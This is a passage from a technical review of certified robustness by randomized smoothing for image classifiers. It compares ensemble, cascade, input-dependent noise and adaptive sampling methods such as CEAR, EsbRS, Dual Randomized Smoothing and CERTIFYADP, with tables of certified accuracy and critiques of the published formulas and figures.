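| 1 AdvMacer + 2 SmoothAdv | 59.4 | 48.2 | 42.2 | 31.0 |

The MACER mixture matches the better member at radius zero and beats both at r = 0.5. Up to that radius it also beats three AdvMacer networks. It loses at r = 1.0 and beyond. Large radii require nearly unanimous votes, and a member that is less steady on easy images makes the vote less unanimous. Someone who cares mainly about small perturbations might reasonably prefer this mixture despite its lower ACR.

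At σ = 1.0, an ensemble of one AdvMacer network and two MACER networks has an ACR of 0.760, lower than a single AdvMacer network (0.794) or a single MACER network (0.768). In the two-class normal model, averaging two members that both classify an image correctly never gives a radius smaller than the lower of their two radii. But the member with the lower radius can differ between images, and the average can be wrong when one member is wrong by a large margin and the other is right by a small one. The ensemble's ACR over a test set can therefore be lower than that of every member.

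### Mixtures in Horváth and colleagues' experiments

Before EsbRS, Horváth and colleagues had tried mixed members in an appendix, with CIFAR-10 networks at σ = 0.25. The accuracy columns are percentages.

| Members | ACR | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothAdv | 0.542 | 74.4 | 56.2 | 48.0 |
| MACER | 0.518 | 77.8 | 52.6 | 39.0 |
| Consistency | 0.546 | 75.2 | 57.0 | 46.6 |
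| SmoothAdv + Consistency | 0.572 | 75.6 | 59.8 | 50.6 |
| All three | 0.567 | 78.4 | 58.8 | 48.0 |

Combining the two strongest networks raised the ACR by 5% over the better one and improved certified accuracy at every radius. Adding a network trained with MACER lowered the ACR and the accuracy at larger radii but raised accuracy at radius zero by almost three percentage points, the same trade-off as in EsbRS.

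Horváth and colleagues judge these gains significantly smaller than those from ensembles of similar networks, and attribute the difference to uneven members. Part of the gap comes from ensemble size. Their ensemble of Consistency networks gained 7% with ten members, while the mixture gained 5% with two. Averaging two members removes half of the private variance and averaging ten removes 90%, so two Consistency networks would probably have gained around 4%. On this rough estimate, the SmoothAdv and Consistency pair does at least as well as a same-method pair, though different seeds alone could produce a one-point difference.

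Members can also be trained by the same method with different settings. For example, three ImageNet networks were trained on SmoothAdv attacks of different strengths. At σ = 1.0, their ensemble had an ACR of 1.065, compared with 1.011 for its best member. The ensemble was less accurate than that member at radius zero (38.6% against 40.6%) and at r = 0.5 (36.0% against 38.6%), but more accurate from r = 1.0 onwards.

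Horváth and colleagues also tested denoised smoothing, in which one network removes noise from the image and an ordinary classifier, trained without noise, labels the result. They put four denoisers, each trained on a different schedule, in front of the same classifier and averaged the outputs. At σ = 0.25 on CIFAR-10, this raised the ACR from 0.378 for the best single denoiser to 0.445, the largest relative gain of any mixture they tried. Accuracy at r = 0.5 rose from 36.8% to 45.8%, while accuracy at r = 0 fell by about a point. Each denoiser-classifier pair was far weaker than a SmoothAdv or Consistency network, which left more room for improvement.

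### CEAR: members trained at different noise levels

In the mixtures above, all members trained with the noise level later used for certification. Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *CEAR*, vary the noise level itself. CEAR uses five members and makes them differ in two ways:

- **Noise.** For a base level σ, each member's training noise is σ plus a random shift of up to σ/2 in either direction. At σ = 0.5, the members train with noise between 0.25 and 0.75.
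- **Temperature.** Each member learns from the class probabilities of a teacher network instead of the correct labels. Dividing the teacher's scores by a temperature before converting them to probabilities makes the probabilities flatter. The five members use temperatures from 2 to 6.

Certification at the chosen σ is the same as for any other ensemble, because the noise used in training does not enter the proof. Outside certification, CEAR adds extra noise to each member's input to hinder attackers. Cohen and colleagues' theorem allows a random base classifier, so a certificate can still hold, but only if the certification run includes the same extra noise. CEAR's published certification algorithm does not include it.

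Sadig and colleagues compare two voting rules. The robust weighted rule averages the members' probabilities, weighting each member in proportion to its certified accuracy on validation images. These weights stay close to equal. If the five members' accuracies were 50%, 48%, 46%, 44% and 42%, their weights would run from 0.22 to 0.18, so the weakest member would keep most of its influence.

The geometric median rule picks the list of probabilities with the smallest total distance to the members' lists, which limits the influence of an outlier. With two classes and an odd number of members, it is equivalent to a majority vote. If three members give the correct class probabilities of 0.9, 0.45 and 0.45, the mean is 0.6 but the median is 0.45, so averaging picks the correct class and the median rule picks the wrong one. Elsewhere the paper describes the computation as averaging log-probabilities.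 That is a different rule, which picks the same class as averaging the raw scores, the method Horváth and colleagues use.

The baselines are a SWEEN ensemble and a single network trained as in Cohen and colleagues' work. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent. "Same noise" is CEAR without varied training noise.

| | σ = 0.5, r = 0 | σ = 0.5, r = 1.0 | σ = 1.0, r = 0 | σ = 1.0, r = 1.0 | σ = 1.0, r = 2.0 |
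|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 64 | 15 | 42 | 11 | 1 |
| SWEEN | 68 | 20 | 43 | 16 | 4 |
| Same noise, weighted | 68 | 22 | 47 | 15 | 4 |
| Same noise, median | 70 | 25 | 47 | 16 | 5 |
| Varied noise, weighted | 68 | 23 | 47 | 20 | 8 |
| Varied noise, median | 63 | 17 | 46 | 18 | 8 |

Varied noise helps clearly at σ = 1.0, where it raises the weighted ensemble's accuracy at r = 1.0 from 15% to 20%. At σ = 0.5 it raises the weighted ensemble's accuracy by about one point and lowers the median ensemble's by eight. Sadig and colleagues conclude that the median rule suits small radii and the weighted rule large ones. Their CIFAR-10 results suggest instead that the better rule depends on whether the members were trained with the same noise or varied noise. With the same noise, the median rule is at least as good as the weighted rule at every radius and noise level, and with varied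 noise the weighted rule is at least as good throughout. Some of the MNIST results do support their conclusion about radius. The median rule is ahead up to r = 0.75 and the weighted rule from r = 1.25, both for members trained with varied noise at σ = 0.5 and for members trained with the same noise at σ = 1.0.

The gains over SWEEN are larger on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. At σ = 0.25, the weighted ensemble with varied noise reaches a certified accuracy of 42% at radius zero and 17% at r = 0.5, compared with 30% and 9% for SWEEN. Members trained at the same noise reach 37% and 16% with the same voting rule, so varied noise accounts for less than half of the gain at both radii.

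Some of CEAR's figures need checking. Sadig and colleagues do not state the number of votes or the failure probability they used. CERTIFY's usual settings cap the radius at 1.91 for σ = 0.5, yet the paper reports 5% certified accuracy for the weighted ensemble on CIFAR-10 at r = 2.0. Reaching 2.0 would take about 218,000 unanimous votes, or a much looser failure probability such as 0.05. On TinyImageNet, the single network's certified accuracy rises from 7% at r = 0.4 to 9% at r = 0.5, which is impossible for one classifier at one noise level.

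The baselines are also weak. At σ = 0.5 and r = 1.0 on CIFAR-10, CEAR's best certified accuracy is 25%. Horváth and colleagues report 22% for a single Gaussian network, 30% for ten of them and 36% for a single Consistency network, and a single AdvMacer network reaches 40%. At σ = 1.0 and r = 2.0, CEAR certifies 8% and a single AdvMacer network 19%. The test images may differ, but the gaps are too wide for that to explain them. CEAR trains all five of its networks with noise augmentation and distillation, without adversarial attacks or a penalty on the radius, and together they certify less at these radii than one network with stronger training.

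## Combining networks by a rule that depends on the input

A mixed ensemble with fixed weights is a compromise, because different members may be better on different images. Setting the weights separately for each image could avoid this, and picking a single network could also save computation. The certificate remains valid if the rule's choice depends only on the noisy copy, or if a proof shows that the choice stays the same throughout the certified distance. Otherwise, the radius has to allow for the worst change in the choice that a perturbation can cause.

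### Minimum-variance weights for two networks

EsbRS, the method of Liu, Hoang and colleagues, includes a scheme that weights two networks by how much their margins vary around the image. Let v₁ and v₂ be the variances of the two margins over a rival class, c their covariance, and w the first network's weight. The ensemble's margin has variance

w² · v₁ + (1 − w)² · v₂ + 2w(1 − w) · c.

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the weight with the lowest variance:

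w = (v₂ − c) / (v₁ + v₂ − 2c).

In the earlier example, with variances of 1 and 4 and a covariance of 0.5, w is 3.5/4 = 0.875, which gives the variance of 0.94. If c exceeds v₁, the formula gives a weight above 1, so the best allowed weight is 1, which drops the noisier network. With several rival classes, EsbRS divides each rival's variance by the square of the smaller of the two members' mean margins and minimizes the sum, so close rivals count most.

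The coefficients in the paper's main text and algorithm correspond to w = (v₂ + c) / (v₁ + v₂ + 2c), which has the wrong sign on the covariance in both the numerator and the denominator. In the example, this formula gives a weight of 0.75 and a variance of 1.00, so combining the networks no longer improves on the better one. The error grows with correlation. At a correlation of 0.82, the covariance is 1.64 and the noisier network should get no weight, but the printed formula gives it a weight of 0.32 and raises the variance to 1.58. When the two variances are equal, the correct and printed formulas both give a weight of one half. The paper's experiment combines two networks from the same training method, so the error would have had little effect there even if the code contained it.

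Finding the best weights is a convex problem for any number of networks, although Liu, Hoang and colleagues test only two because they argue that the problem is non-convex and intractable for more. The objective is a sum of variances with positive coefficients, and the variance of a weighted average is a convex function of the weights because a variance can never be negative. Standard software for quadratic programs solves the problem almost instantly for ten networks.

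A more serious weakness is that the lowest variance does not always give the largest radius, because the radius also depends on the mean margin. Suppose the network with variance 1 has a mean margin of 0.5 and the one with variance 4 has a mean margin of 2, again with a covariance of 0.5. Their individual radii are 0.50σ and 1.00σ. The minimum-variance combination puts most of the weight on the weaker network and has a radius of 0.71σ, while equal weights give 1.02σ.

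The paper compares four classifiers on 500 CIFAR-10 images at σ = 0.25, using AdvMacer networks.

| Classifier | ACR | Accuracy at r = 0 | Certification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.554 | 76.0% | 8.9 s |
| Two networks, equal weights | 0.572 | 76.0% | 18.0 s |
| Two networks, max-margin | 0.567 | 75.4% | 19.6 s |
| Two networks, EsbRS weights | 0.576 | 76.6% | 26.3 s |

Using EsbRS weights instead of equal weights raises ACR by 0.004, which could be due to different random seeds, and takes 46% longer. The 4% improvement that Liu, Hoang and colleagues report is relative to a single network. Three AdvMacer networks with equal weights reach an ACR of 0.583 and should take about 27 seconds, so a third network is a better use of the extra time for anyone able to train it.

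### Weights computed around the clean image

To estimate the variances, EsbRS draws ten noisy copies of the image. It also makes ten altered versions of each network by adding a little noise to 30% of the parameters, to imitate training from different seeds. But certification uses two trained networks with fixed seeds, so the altered versions add variance that is not present in the votes.

The way EsbRS computes its weights also undermines its certificate. The paper's robustness theorem allows weights that depend on the input, and its proof treats the whole ensemble as one fixed function. That is correct if the ensemble computes new weights from each noisy copy, but the published algorithm computes them from noise around the query image. The timings suggest that it did so once per image. Computing the weights takes 200 forward passes, and repeating this for each of CERTIFY's 100,100 noisy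 copies would take about half an hour per image at the speed in the table.

The same procedure would produce different weights at a perturbed image, and the certificate does not cover that change. Suppose that, on nearly every noisy copy near x, one network favours "cat" and the other favours "dog" by the same amount, so the ensemble returns the choice of whichever network has more weight. If the first network is slightly steadier around x, its weight might be 0.51. The ensemble then votes "cat" on nearly every copy, and CERTIFY reports a radius close to its maximum. A tiny perturbation that makes the second network the steadier one could lower the first network's weight to 0.49 and change the answer to "dog".

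The ACR of 0.576 therefore describes only a system that keeps the weights it computed at the clean image. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) does the same with input-dependent noise. Its method generates the noise settings from the clean image and holds them fixed for every perturbation of that image, so Cohen and colleagues' argument applies. But a classifier that receives a perturbed image does not have the clean one and cannot recover its settings, so the certified classifier cannot be run on an attacked input.

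EsbRS's algorithm also takes a "target label" as input and measures the margins in favour of that class. If this is the true label, the weights depend on information that is unavailable in practice. If it is a first guess at the majority class, that guess is another choice that can change with the input.

A rule that depends only on the noisy copy avoids these problems. The max-margin rule is an example, though its ACR here is lower than with equal weights. A small network that outputs weights for each noisy copy would also avoid these problems and would add only one forward pass per copy.

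### Cascades that return the first certified answer

A cascade runs several classifiers in a fixed order on the same image. It returns the answer and certificate of the first one that can certify a chosen radius. If none can, it returns the last classifier's answer without a certificate. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* that the cascade's certificate can be false even though each certificate is valid for the classifier that issued it.

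Their counterexample needs only two classifiers, and a version of it works on a line. Suppose the required radius is 0.5. Classifier 1 returns "dog" at every position above 0, and classifier 2 returns "cat" at every position below 1.

| Position | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | "dog", boundary 0.3 away, not certified | "cat", boundary 0.7 away, certified | "cat", certified |
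| 0.6 | "dog", boundary 0.6 away, certified | "cat", boundary 0.4 away, not certified | "dog", certified |

The two positions are only 0.3 apart, yet the cascade certifies a different answer at each with a radius of 0.5. Classifier 2 still returns "cat" at 0.6, as its certificate guaranteed, but the cascade no longer uses its answer.

Mangal and colleagues turned the counterexample into an attack. For each classifier that disagrees with the cascade's answer, the attack searches for a nearby image on which that classifier can certify its answer and none of the earlier ones can. It also tries to change the answer of the last classifier, which the cascade uses when no classifier can certify its answer. They ran the attack on cascades of two to seven networks that Wong and colleagues trained in 2018. These networks certify with a deterministic method instead of randomized smoothing. The table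 gives percentages of the test set for the larger architecture. An L∞ limit restricts how much each pixel value can change.

| Test | Best single network, certified | Cascade, claimed | Cascade, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L∞ 0.1 | 95.6 | 96.3 | 13.3 |
| MNIST, L2 1.58 | 44.0 | 74.5 | 35.8 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 16.0 | 20.8 | 17.2 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 36/255 | 50.3 | 58.7 | 57.2 |

Every cascade had false certificates. Mangal and colleagues write that accuracy under attack was "almost always" below the best single network's certified accuracy, but their figures show this in seven of 15 settings, all seven on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack stayed above the best single network's certified accuracy. But surviving one attack is weaker evidence than a certificate, and a better attack could lower the cascades' accuracy.

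SWEEN's early-stopping rule also runs the members in order, but it is applied separately to each noisy copy before CERTIFY counts the votes, so the counterexample does not apply. The problem arises when a system certifies the members first and then chooses among them.

### Voting with certificates

Mangal and colleagues propose weighted voting as a sound replacement. Each classifier votes for its answer, and the ensemble returns the class with the most total weight. The ensemble certifies that class if, for each rival class, the classifiers that certify the winner have more combined weight than the uncertified classifiers plus those that certify the rival. In the worst case, every uncertified classifier switches to the same rival within the radius, but the certified classifiers cannot switch, so the ensemble's answer stays the same.

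A vote can certify more images than any of its members, depending on which images each member certifies. Suppose each of three classifiers certifies the correct answer on 50 of 100 images, and exactly two of the three certify each of the first 75 images. Then the vote certifies 75.

The real networks rarely certified the same image, because Wong and colleagues had trained each one on the images that the earlier ones could not certify. With equal weights, one MNIST ensemble certified 0.01% of images, while its best member certified 95.5%. When the weights were learned, almost all the weight went to one network, and the ensemble matched its best member in 14 of 15 settings but never beat it. Mangal and colleagues then trained three networks from different seeds on all the images. Equal-weight voting was worse than the best single network in all eight settings, slightly in some and clearly in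 others.

The loss for similar networks occurs because, when three equally weighted classifiers agree on an image, the vote can certify a distance only if at least two of them can. The vote's radius is therefore the middle one, so radii of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 give 0.5. Soft voting before smoothing can give a larger radius than any of the three because it combines the scores on each noisy copy. Voting on certificates is mainly useful when the members certify by different methods, or when only their final answers are available.

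### A cascade of smoothed classifiers with a valid radius

A cascade can try its classifiers in order and still be certified if the certificate also covers the classifiers that abstained. *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Jeong and Shin, 2023) applies this to smoothed classifiers with different noise levels. It tries the largest σ first and accepts that classifier's prediction if the majority-class probability exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, it tries the next smaller σ.

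If the cascade stops at noise level σ_k with answer A, the radius is the smaller of two distances. The first is the usual σ_k · Φ⁻¹(p_A). The second is the shortest distance at which any earlier classifier could start returning a different class. For a classifier with noise level σ_j that gives another class probability q, this distance is σ_j · Φ⁻¹(1 − q), where q could reach one half.

For example, if a classifier at σ = 1.0 abstains and the next, at σ = 0.25, returns "cat" with probability 0.99, the second classifier alone gives a radius of 0.58. If the first classifier had given "dog" a probability of 0.2, it could return "dog" only at distances beyond 0.84, so the radius would stay at 0.58. If it had given "dog" 0.45, the radius would fall to 0.13. An earlier classifier that comes close to returning the wrong class can therefore remove most of the certified radius, even though it abstained.

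### Dual Randomized Smoothing

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2026), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, choose the noise level σ directly for each input. For the same classifier, the σ that gives the largest radius varies widely between images, and no single σ works well at both small and large radii. They prove that if σ(x) is constant within a distance R_σ of x, and ordinary smoothing with that σ gives a radius of R_c, then the smoothed classifier's prediction cannot change within the smaller of R_σ and R_c.

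The published proof bounds how fast the smoothed probabilities change with distance, but a more direct argument also works. Within R_σ, the system behaves exactly like an ordinary smoothed classifier with one fixed σ, and Cohen and colleagues' theorem certifies that classifier up to R_c. The values of σ(x) beyond R_σ do not matter.

Earlier methods kept σ constant by storing a region around each image they had certified and reusing its noise level for later images in that region. This makes the answers depend on the order in which images arrive and prevents the system from processing them in parallel. Sun, Mao and Vechev instead treat the choice of σ as a classification problem and certify it with randomized smoothing:

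1. A network called the variance estimator looks at noisy copies of the image and votes for one of a few noise levels, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. The noise for this step has a fixed level σ_e.
2. CERTIFY returns the winning noise level and the radius R_σ within which that choice cannot change.
3. CERTIFY runs again with the chosen noise level on the image classifier, and returns a class and the radius R_c.
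4. The system reports the smaller of the two radii.

Each run of CERTIFY gets half of the allowed failure probability, so the probability that at least one fails is at most the allowed total, even if the failures are related. Halving the failure probability shortens the radius very little. When the classifier wins 80% of 100,000 votes at σ = 1.0, the radius falls from 0.828 to 0.827.

The fixed level σ_e should be at least as large as the largest candidate, because CERTIFY's maximum radius also limits R_σ. With 10,000 votes and a failure probability of 0.0005, that maximum is 3.17σ_e, which is only 0.79 at σ_e = 0.25, however good the classifier is. Sun, Mao and Vechev use σ_e = 1.0.

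To train the estimator, they compute each training image's approximate radius at every candidate noise level, using 100 votes. They convert the radii into soft labels, giving each noise level a share that grows with its radius. Radii of 0, 1.6 and 0 give labels of 0.14, 0.71 and 0.14. Radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 give almost equal labels, because a wrong choice matters less on such an image. Consistency training makes the estimator's votes more one-sided, which enlarges R_σ. Finally, they fine-tune the image classifier on the noise levels that the estimator chooses.

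### Results and cost

The base classifier for CIFAR-10 is a diffusion model that removes the noise, followed by a large pretrained image classifier. The table gives certified accuracy in percent, with 10,000 votes and a total failure probability of 0.001. Multiscale is Jeong and Shin's cascade, with a fine-tuned diffusion model.

| CIFAR-10 | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
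| Fixed σ = 0.25 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 28.6 | 11.2 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 19.3 | 10.3 | 4.9 |
| Dual, same classifier | 68.3 | 41.3 | 19.9 | 7.6 | 3.5 |
| Multiscale, fine-tuned | 76.5 | 39.2 | 21.3 | 11.4 | 5.3 |
| Dual, fine-tuned | 70.5 | 45.3 | 24.7 | 12.5 | 6.7 |

Fine-tuned Dual Randomized Smoothing beats Multiscale at every radius in the table except zero, where it is six percentage points behind. Its relative gains of 15.6% at r = 0.5 and 15.7% at r = 1.0 correspond to 6.1 and 3.4 points.

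The comparison with fixed noise is less favourable than the paper's summary suggests. Without fine-tuning, the dual system has lower certified accuracy than the best fixed σ at every radius, and lower than σ = 0.5 at every radius that σ = 0.5 can certify. With fine-tuning, it beats the best fixed σ only from r = 1.5, and the fixed-σ classifiers in the table were not fine-tuned. The dual system does certify some images at large radii while keeping far more accuracy at small radii than σ = 1.0 does. For radii up to 1.0, a fixed σ of 0.25 or 0.5 does better.

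On ImageNet, with candidate σ values of 0.5 and 1.0, the fine-tuned dual system certifies 60.6% of images at r = 0.5 and 48.0% at r = 1.0. This is better than Multiscale (55.8% and 41.0%) but worse than a fixed σ of 0.5 without fine-tuning (64.4% and 52.4%). At r = 2.0, the dual system certifies 17.0%, compared with 25.2% for Multiscale and 24.0% for a fixed σ of 1.0.

Part of the loss comes from the estimator, which may pick a poor noise level, or pick a good one with too little confidence to certify the choice at a large radius. More candidates make both problems worse. On CIFAR-10, adding 0.75 as a fourth noise level lowered certified accuracy at every radius. Removing 1.0 from the original three raised it at radii up to 1.5 but reduced it to zero from 1.75 onward.

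Certification took 22.6 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing and an average of 20.2 for Multiscale, which takes 14.1 to 42.2 seconds depending on how many noise levels it tries. Training takes a lot of compute on large datasets because it requires computing the radii for the estimator's labels. This step took six GPU-hours on CIFAR-10 and about 5,400 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, training the estimator on 20% of the images made little difference, so the ImageNet computation could probably be much smaller.

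### Routing to expert networks

The theorem allows a different classifier at each noise level, so the estimator can act as a router that sends each image to an expert, a network trained for the chosen σ. The choice of expert does not change within the router's certified radius of x, so the reported radius is again the smaller of the router's and the expert's. The experts could also certify by deterministic methods instead of smoothing, though Sun, Mao and Vechev leave this to future work.

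They tested routing on CIFAR-10 with one expert for σ = 0.25 and another for σ = 1.0. When they replaced an off-the-shelf pair with a stronger pair and retrained only the router, the routed system's certified accuracy improved. Adding an expert does require new training labels, since its radii must be computed on the training images.

A router runs one expert per image, so the compute needed for certification barely grows with the number of experts, whereas an equal-weight ensemble runs them all. However, the routed system's radius on any image cannot exceed the chosen expert's, so even a perfect router would only match the best expert for each image. Soft voting, which averages the experts' scores on the same noisy copy, can certify images that no expert can certify alone.

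## Using fewer noisy samples and fewer networks per sample

Soft voting runs every network on every noisy copy, so certifying one image with ten networks takes about a million forward passes. Horváth and colleagues reduce both the number of noisy copies and the number of networks run on each. CERTIFYADP, an adaptive version of CERTIFY, stops drawing noisy copies once it can determine whether an image is robust at a chosen radius. K-consensus skips the remaining networks on any copy where the first few agree.

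### CERTIFYADP step by step

The user fixes a target radius r before certification starts. An image has a certified radius of at least r if p_A is at least Φ(r/σ). At σ = 0.25, this threshold is 0.841 for r = 0.25, 0.977 for r = 0.5 and 0.9987 for r = 0.75. CERTIFYADP tests p_A against the threshold in s stages of increasing size:

1. Draw 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent class as the guess, as CERTIFY does.
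2. Draw the stage's fresh noisy copies, count the votes for the guessed class, and compute a Clopper–Pearson lower bound on p_A that fails with probability at most α/s.
3. If the lower bound reaches the threshold, return the class.
4. Otherwise, unless this is the last stage, compute an upper bound on p_A that fails with probability at most β/(s − 1). If even the upper bound is below the threshold, abstain.
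5. Otherwise, discard the votes and move on to the next stage. After the last stage, abstain.

Horváth and colleagues mostly use four stages of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 copies, with α and β both 0.001. The table shows what each stage can do at σ = 0.25, based on the Clopper–Pearson formula. The last two columns are for a target radius of 0.25.

| Stage | Copies | Largest radius a unanimous vote can certify | Abstain if the vote share is at most | Certify if the vote share is at least |
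|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.35 | 70% | 96% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.60 | 80% | 88% |
| 3 | 10,000 | 0.79 | 82.9% | 85.4% |
| 4 | 120,000 | 0.95 | – | 84.5% |

The first 100 copies are enough to settle many images at r = 0.25. If p_A is 0.99, they certify the image 99.7% of the time, and if p_A is 0.6, they lead to an abstention about 98% of the time. Only images with p_A close to 0.841 need the later stages.

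At r = 0.75, no image can pass before the third stage, because even 1,000 unanimous votes certify a radius of only 0.60. The third stage requires at least 9,998 votes out of 10,000. The first stage still rejects an image when four or more of its 100 copies go to other classes. An image with 96 votes is therefore certified at a target of 0.25 but rejected at 0.75.

### Why the guarantee survives several looks at the data

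Stopping as soon as the result looks good would normally increase the error rate, because each stage adds another chance of wrongly certifying the image. To prevent this, Horváth and colleagues use a Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed failure probability among the tests.

**A returned certificate is valid with confidence 1 − α.** A certificate can be false only if the lower bound exceeds the true p_A in at least one of the s stages. This happens with probability at most α/s in each stage, so at most α in total, whether or not the stages are independent. With four stages and α = 0.001, each bound may fail with probability at most 0.00025.

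**CERTIFYADP rarely abstains early by mistake.** If p_A is high enough for radius r, it abstains early only when one of the s − 1 upper bounds falls below p_A, which happens with probability at most β in total. A larger β makes it give up on images sooner and may lose some that it could have certified, but cannot produce a false certificate.

**The largest certifiable radius need not shrink.** With n unanimous votes, CERTIFY's lower bound is α^(1/n). The last stage of CERTIFYADP gives (α/s)^(1/n_s), where n_s is its number of copies. The two are equal when

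n_s = n · (1 + ln s / ln(1/α)).

For n = 100,000, α = 0.001 and four stages, n_s is 120,069. Horváth and colleagues use 120,000, and the 69 missing samples have a negligible effect on the largest radius. When the vote is split, the bounds can differ even if the maximum radii are equal, but the loss is also tiny. Both procedures need about 84.5% of the votes at r = 0.25.

The correction would also let CERTIFYADP report a slightly larger radius than it does. All the lower bounds hold at once with confidence 1 − α, so the radius implied by the bound at the stage where it stops is also valid. For an image with 100 unanimous votes, it could report 0.35 instead of "at least 0.25".

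That figure would still be a poor guide to the image's true radius, which might be 0.9. CERTIFYADP gives a yes or no at one radius, so it cannot replace CERTIFY when someone wants the radius itself or the ACR. Separate tests at several radii can trace part of the accuracy curve. Tests at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 together take about 15% as long as one run of CERTIFY, according to Horváth and colleagues' timings for ten networks at σ = 0.25. If all three answers must hold at once, α has to be divided among the three tests.

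### A few images account for most of the samples

The saving depends on how many images reach the last stage. For ten Consistency-trained ResNet110s on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25 and r = 0.25, 84.8% of images stopped after the first stage, 10.2% after the second, 4.2% after the third and 0.8% after the fourth. An image that reaches the fourth stage uses 131,200 copies, including the first 100 for the guess, which is more than CERTIFY's 100,100. The average was about 1,800 copies, a 55-fold reduction, and the four of the 500 images that reached the last stage used 58% of all the copies.

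A single image can therefore change the main reported reduction. In another run with the same ensemble and target, three images reached the last stage instead of four, and the reduction was 67-fold instead of 55-fold.

At r = 0.75, more than half of the images did not stop until the third stage, and 8.6% reached the fourth. The average rose to 17,600 copies per image, and the reduction fell to 5.7-fold. The reduction depends largely on the ratio of the target radius to σ, because the four stages can certify radii only up to about 1.4σ, 2.4σ, 3.1σ and 3.8σ, respectively.

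The same pattern appears on ImageNet. For three ResNet50s, certification was 42 times faster at r = 0.5 and σ = 0.25, but only 3.2 times faster at r = 3.5 and σ = 1.0, where only the last stage can certify anything. Using two graphics cards, Horváth and colleagues measured about 4.5 seconds per image in the first setting and 59 in the second, compared with 189 for CERTIFY.

The reduction in sampling also depends on the stage sizes. With a single Gaussian-trained network at σ = 0.25 and r = 0.25, stages of 30,000, 60,000, 90,000 and 120,000 copies reduced sampling only 3.1-fold, because even the easiest image takes 30,000 copies. Two stages of 1,000 and 110,000 copies reduced it 10-fold, the usual four stages 20-fold, and five stages starting at 100 copies 24-fold. More stages allow earlier stopping, but they tighten the Bonferroni correction and discard more votes.

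CERTIFYADP certifies an image just as quickly when the certified class is wrong. With the ten Consistency networks at r = 0.25, it certified about 84% of images, but the certified class was correct on only 70%. The smoothed classifier is reliably wrong on the other 13% or so. (The published table seems to have its "abstained" and "certified" columns swapped, since as printed it shows images certified at r = 0.75 with only 100 votes.)

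### K-consensus

K-consensus reduces the number of networks that process each noisy copy. Horváth and colleagues rank the members by their accuracy on noisy held-out images, then run the best K members on each copy. If these all predict the same class, that class is the copy's vote, and the other members do not run. Otherwise, the whole ensemble runs and votes as usual.

As with SWEEN's early exit, the decision to stop depends only on the noisy copy, so the certificate stays valid for the ensemble with its stopping rule. The full ensemble can classify the same copy differently when K members agree weakly and the others disagree strongly.

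If a share c of the noisy copies reaches consensus after K networks, an ensemble of k networks runs c·K + (1 − c)·k networks per copy on average. With k = 10, K = 5 and c = 0.74, that is 6.3 networks, a 1.59-fold saving. The saving can never exceed a factor of k/K.

The table gives results for Consistency-trained networks at σ = 0.25, without adaptive sampling. The last column is the ensemble size divided by the measured speed-up.

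| Ensemble | K | ACR | Speed-up | Networks per copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet110 | – | 0.546 | 10.0 | 1 |
| 10 ResNet110s | 2 | 0.576 | 3.25 | 3.1 |
| 10 ResNet110s | 5 | 0.583 | 1.59 | 6.3 |
| 10 ResNet110s | all | 0.583 | 1.00 | 10 |
| 50 ResNet20s | 2 | 0.544 | 6.50 | 7.7 |
| 50 ResNet20s | 10 | 0.551 | 2.01 | 24.9 |
| 50 ResNet20s | all | 0.551 | 1.00 | 50 |

K-consensus with K = 2 keeps 81% of the ACR gain from ensembling ten ResNet110s and runs 3.25 times as fast as the full ensemble. An ensemble of three networks, all run on every noisy sample, takes about the same compute. Judging by how much private variance each ensemble removes, three networks should keep about 74% of the gain from ten. K-consensus is probably a little better here, but it requires training ten networks instead of three.

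For the small networks, the smaller ensemble needs less computation. Three ResNet20s also reach an ACR of 0.544, and they run three networks per copy, while the ensemble of 50 with K = 2 runs 7.7 on average. K-consensus is a good way to speed up an existing large ensemble, but it does not make building one worthwhile.

### The combined speed-up, compared fairly

Adaptive sampling works best at small radii and K-consensus at large radii. At small radii, few copies remain after adaptive sampling, so K-consensus can save little more. At large radii, more images go through the later stages, but those images have a p_A near 1, so the members nearly always agree. With K = 5 at σ = 0.25, the first five members agreed on 39% of copies at r = 0.25 and on 88% at r = 0.75.

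| σ | r | Certified accuracy | Reduction in copies | Reduction in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 70.4% | 55.2 | 67.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 60.6% | 18.1 | 25.1 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 52.0% | 5.7 | 10.1 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 38.6% | 14.8 | 24.0 |
| 0.50 | 1.50 | 26.2% | 6.4 | 12.3 |

These figures are for ten Consistency-trained ResNet110s on CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy was within half a percentage point of that obtained with CERTIFY and the full ensemble.

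The 67-fold speed-up is relative to the ensemble under CERTIFY, which takes ten times as long as a single network. At r = 0.75, where the speed-up is about 10-fold, the accelerated ensemble takes about as long as one network under CERTIFY.

A single network can also use adaptive sampling, with gains of up to about 34-fold from the same four stages. The next table gives seconds per image at σ = 0.25, calculated by dividing Horváth and colleagues' certification times by their speed-ups.

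| Target radius | One network, CERTIFY | One network, CERTIFYADP | Ten networks, CERTIFY | Ten networks, CERTIFYADP and K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 29.7 | 0.9 | 297 | 4.4 |
| 0.75 | 29.7 | 5.5 | 297 | 29.5 |

An ensemble of ten networks takes about five times as long as a single network, instead of ten times, when both use the best available shortcuts. The ensemble raises certified accuracy from 66.0% to 70.4% at r = 0.25 and from 46.4% to 52.0% at r = 0.75.

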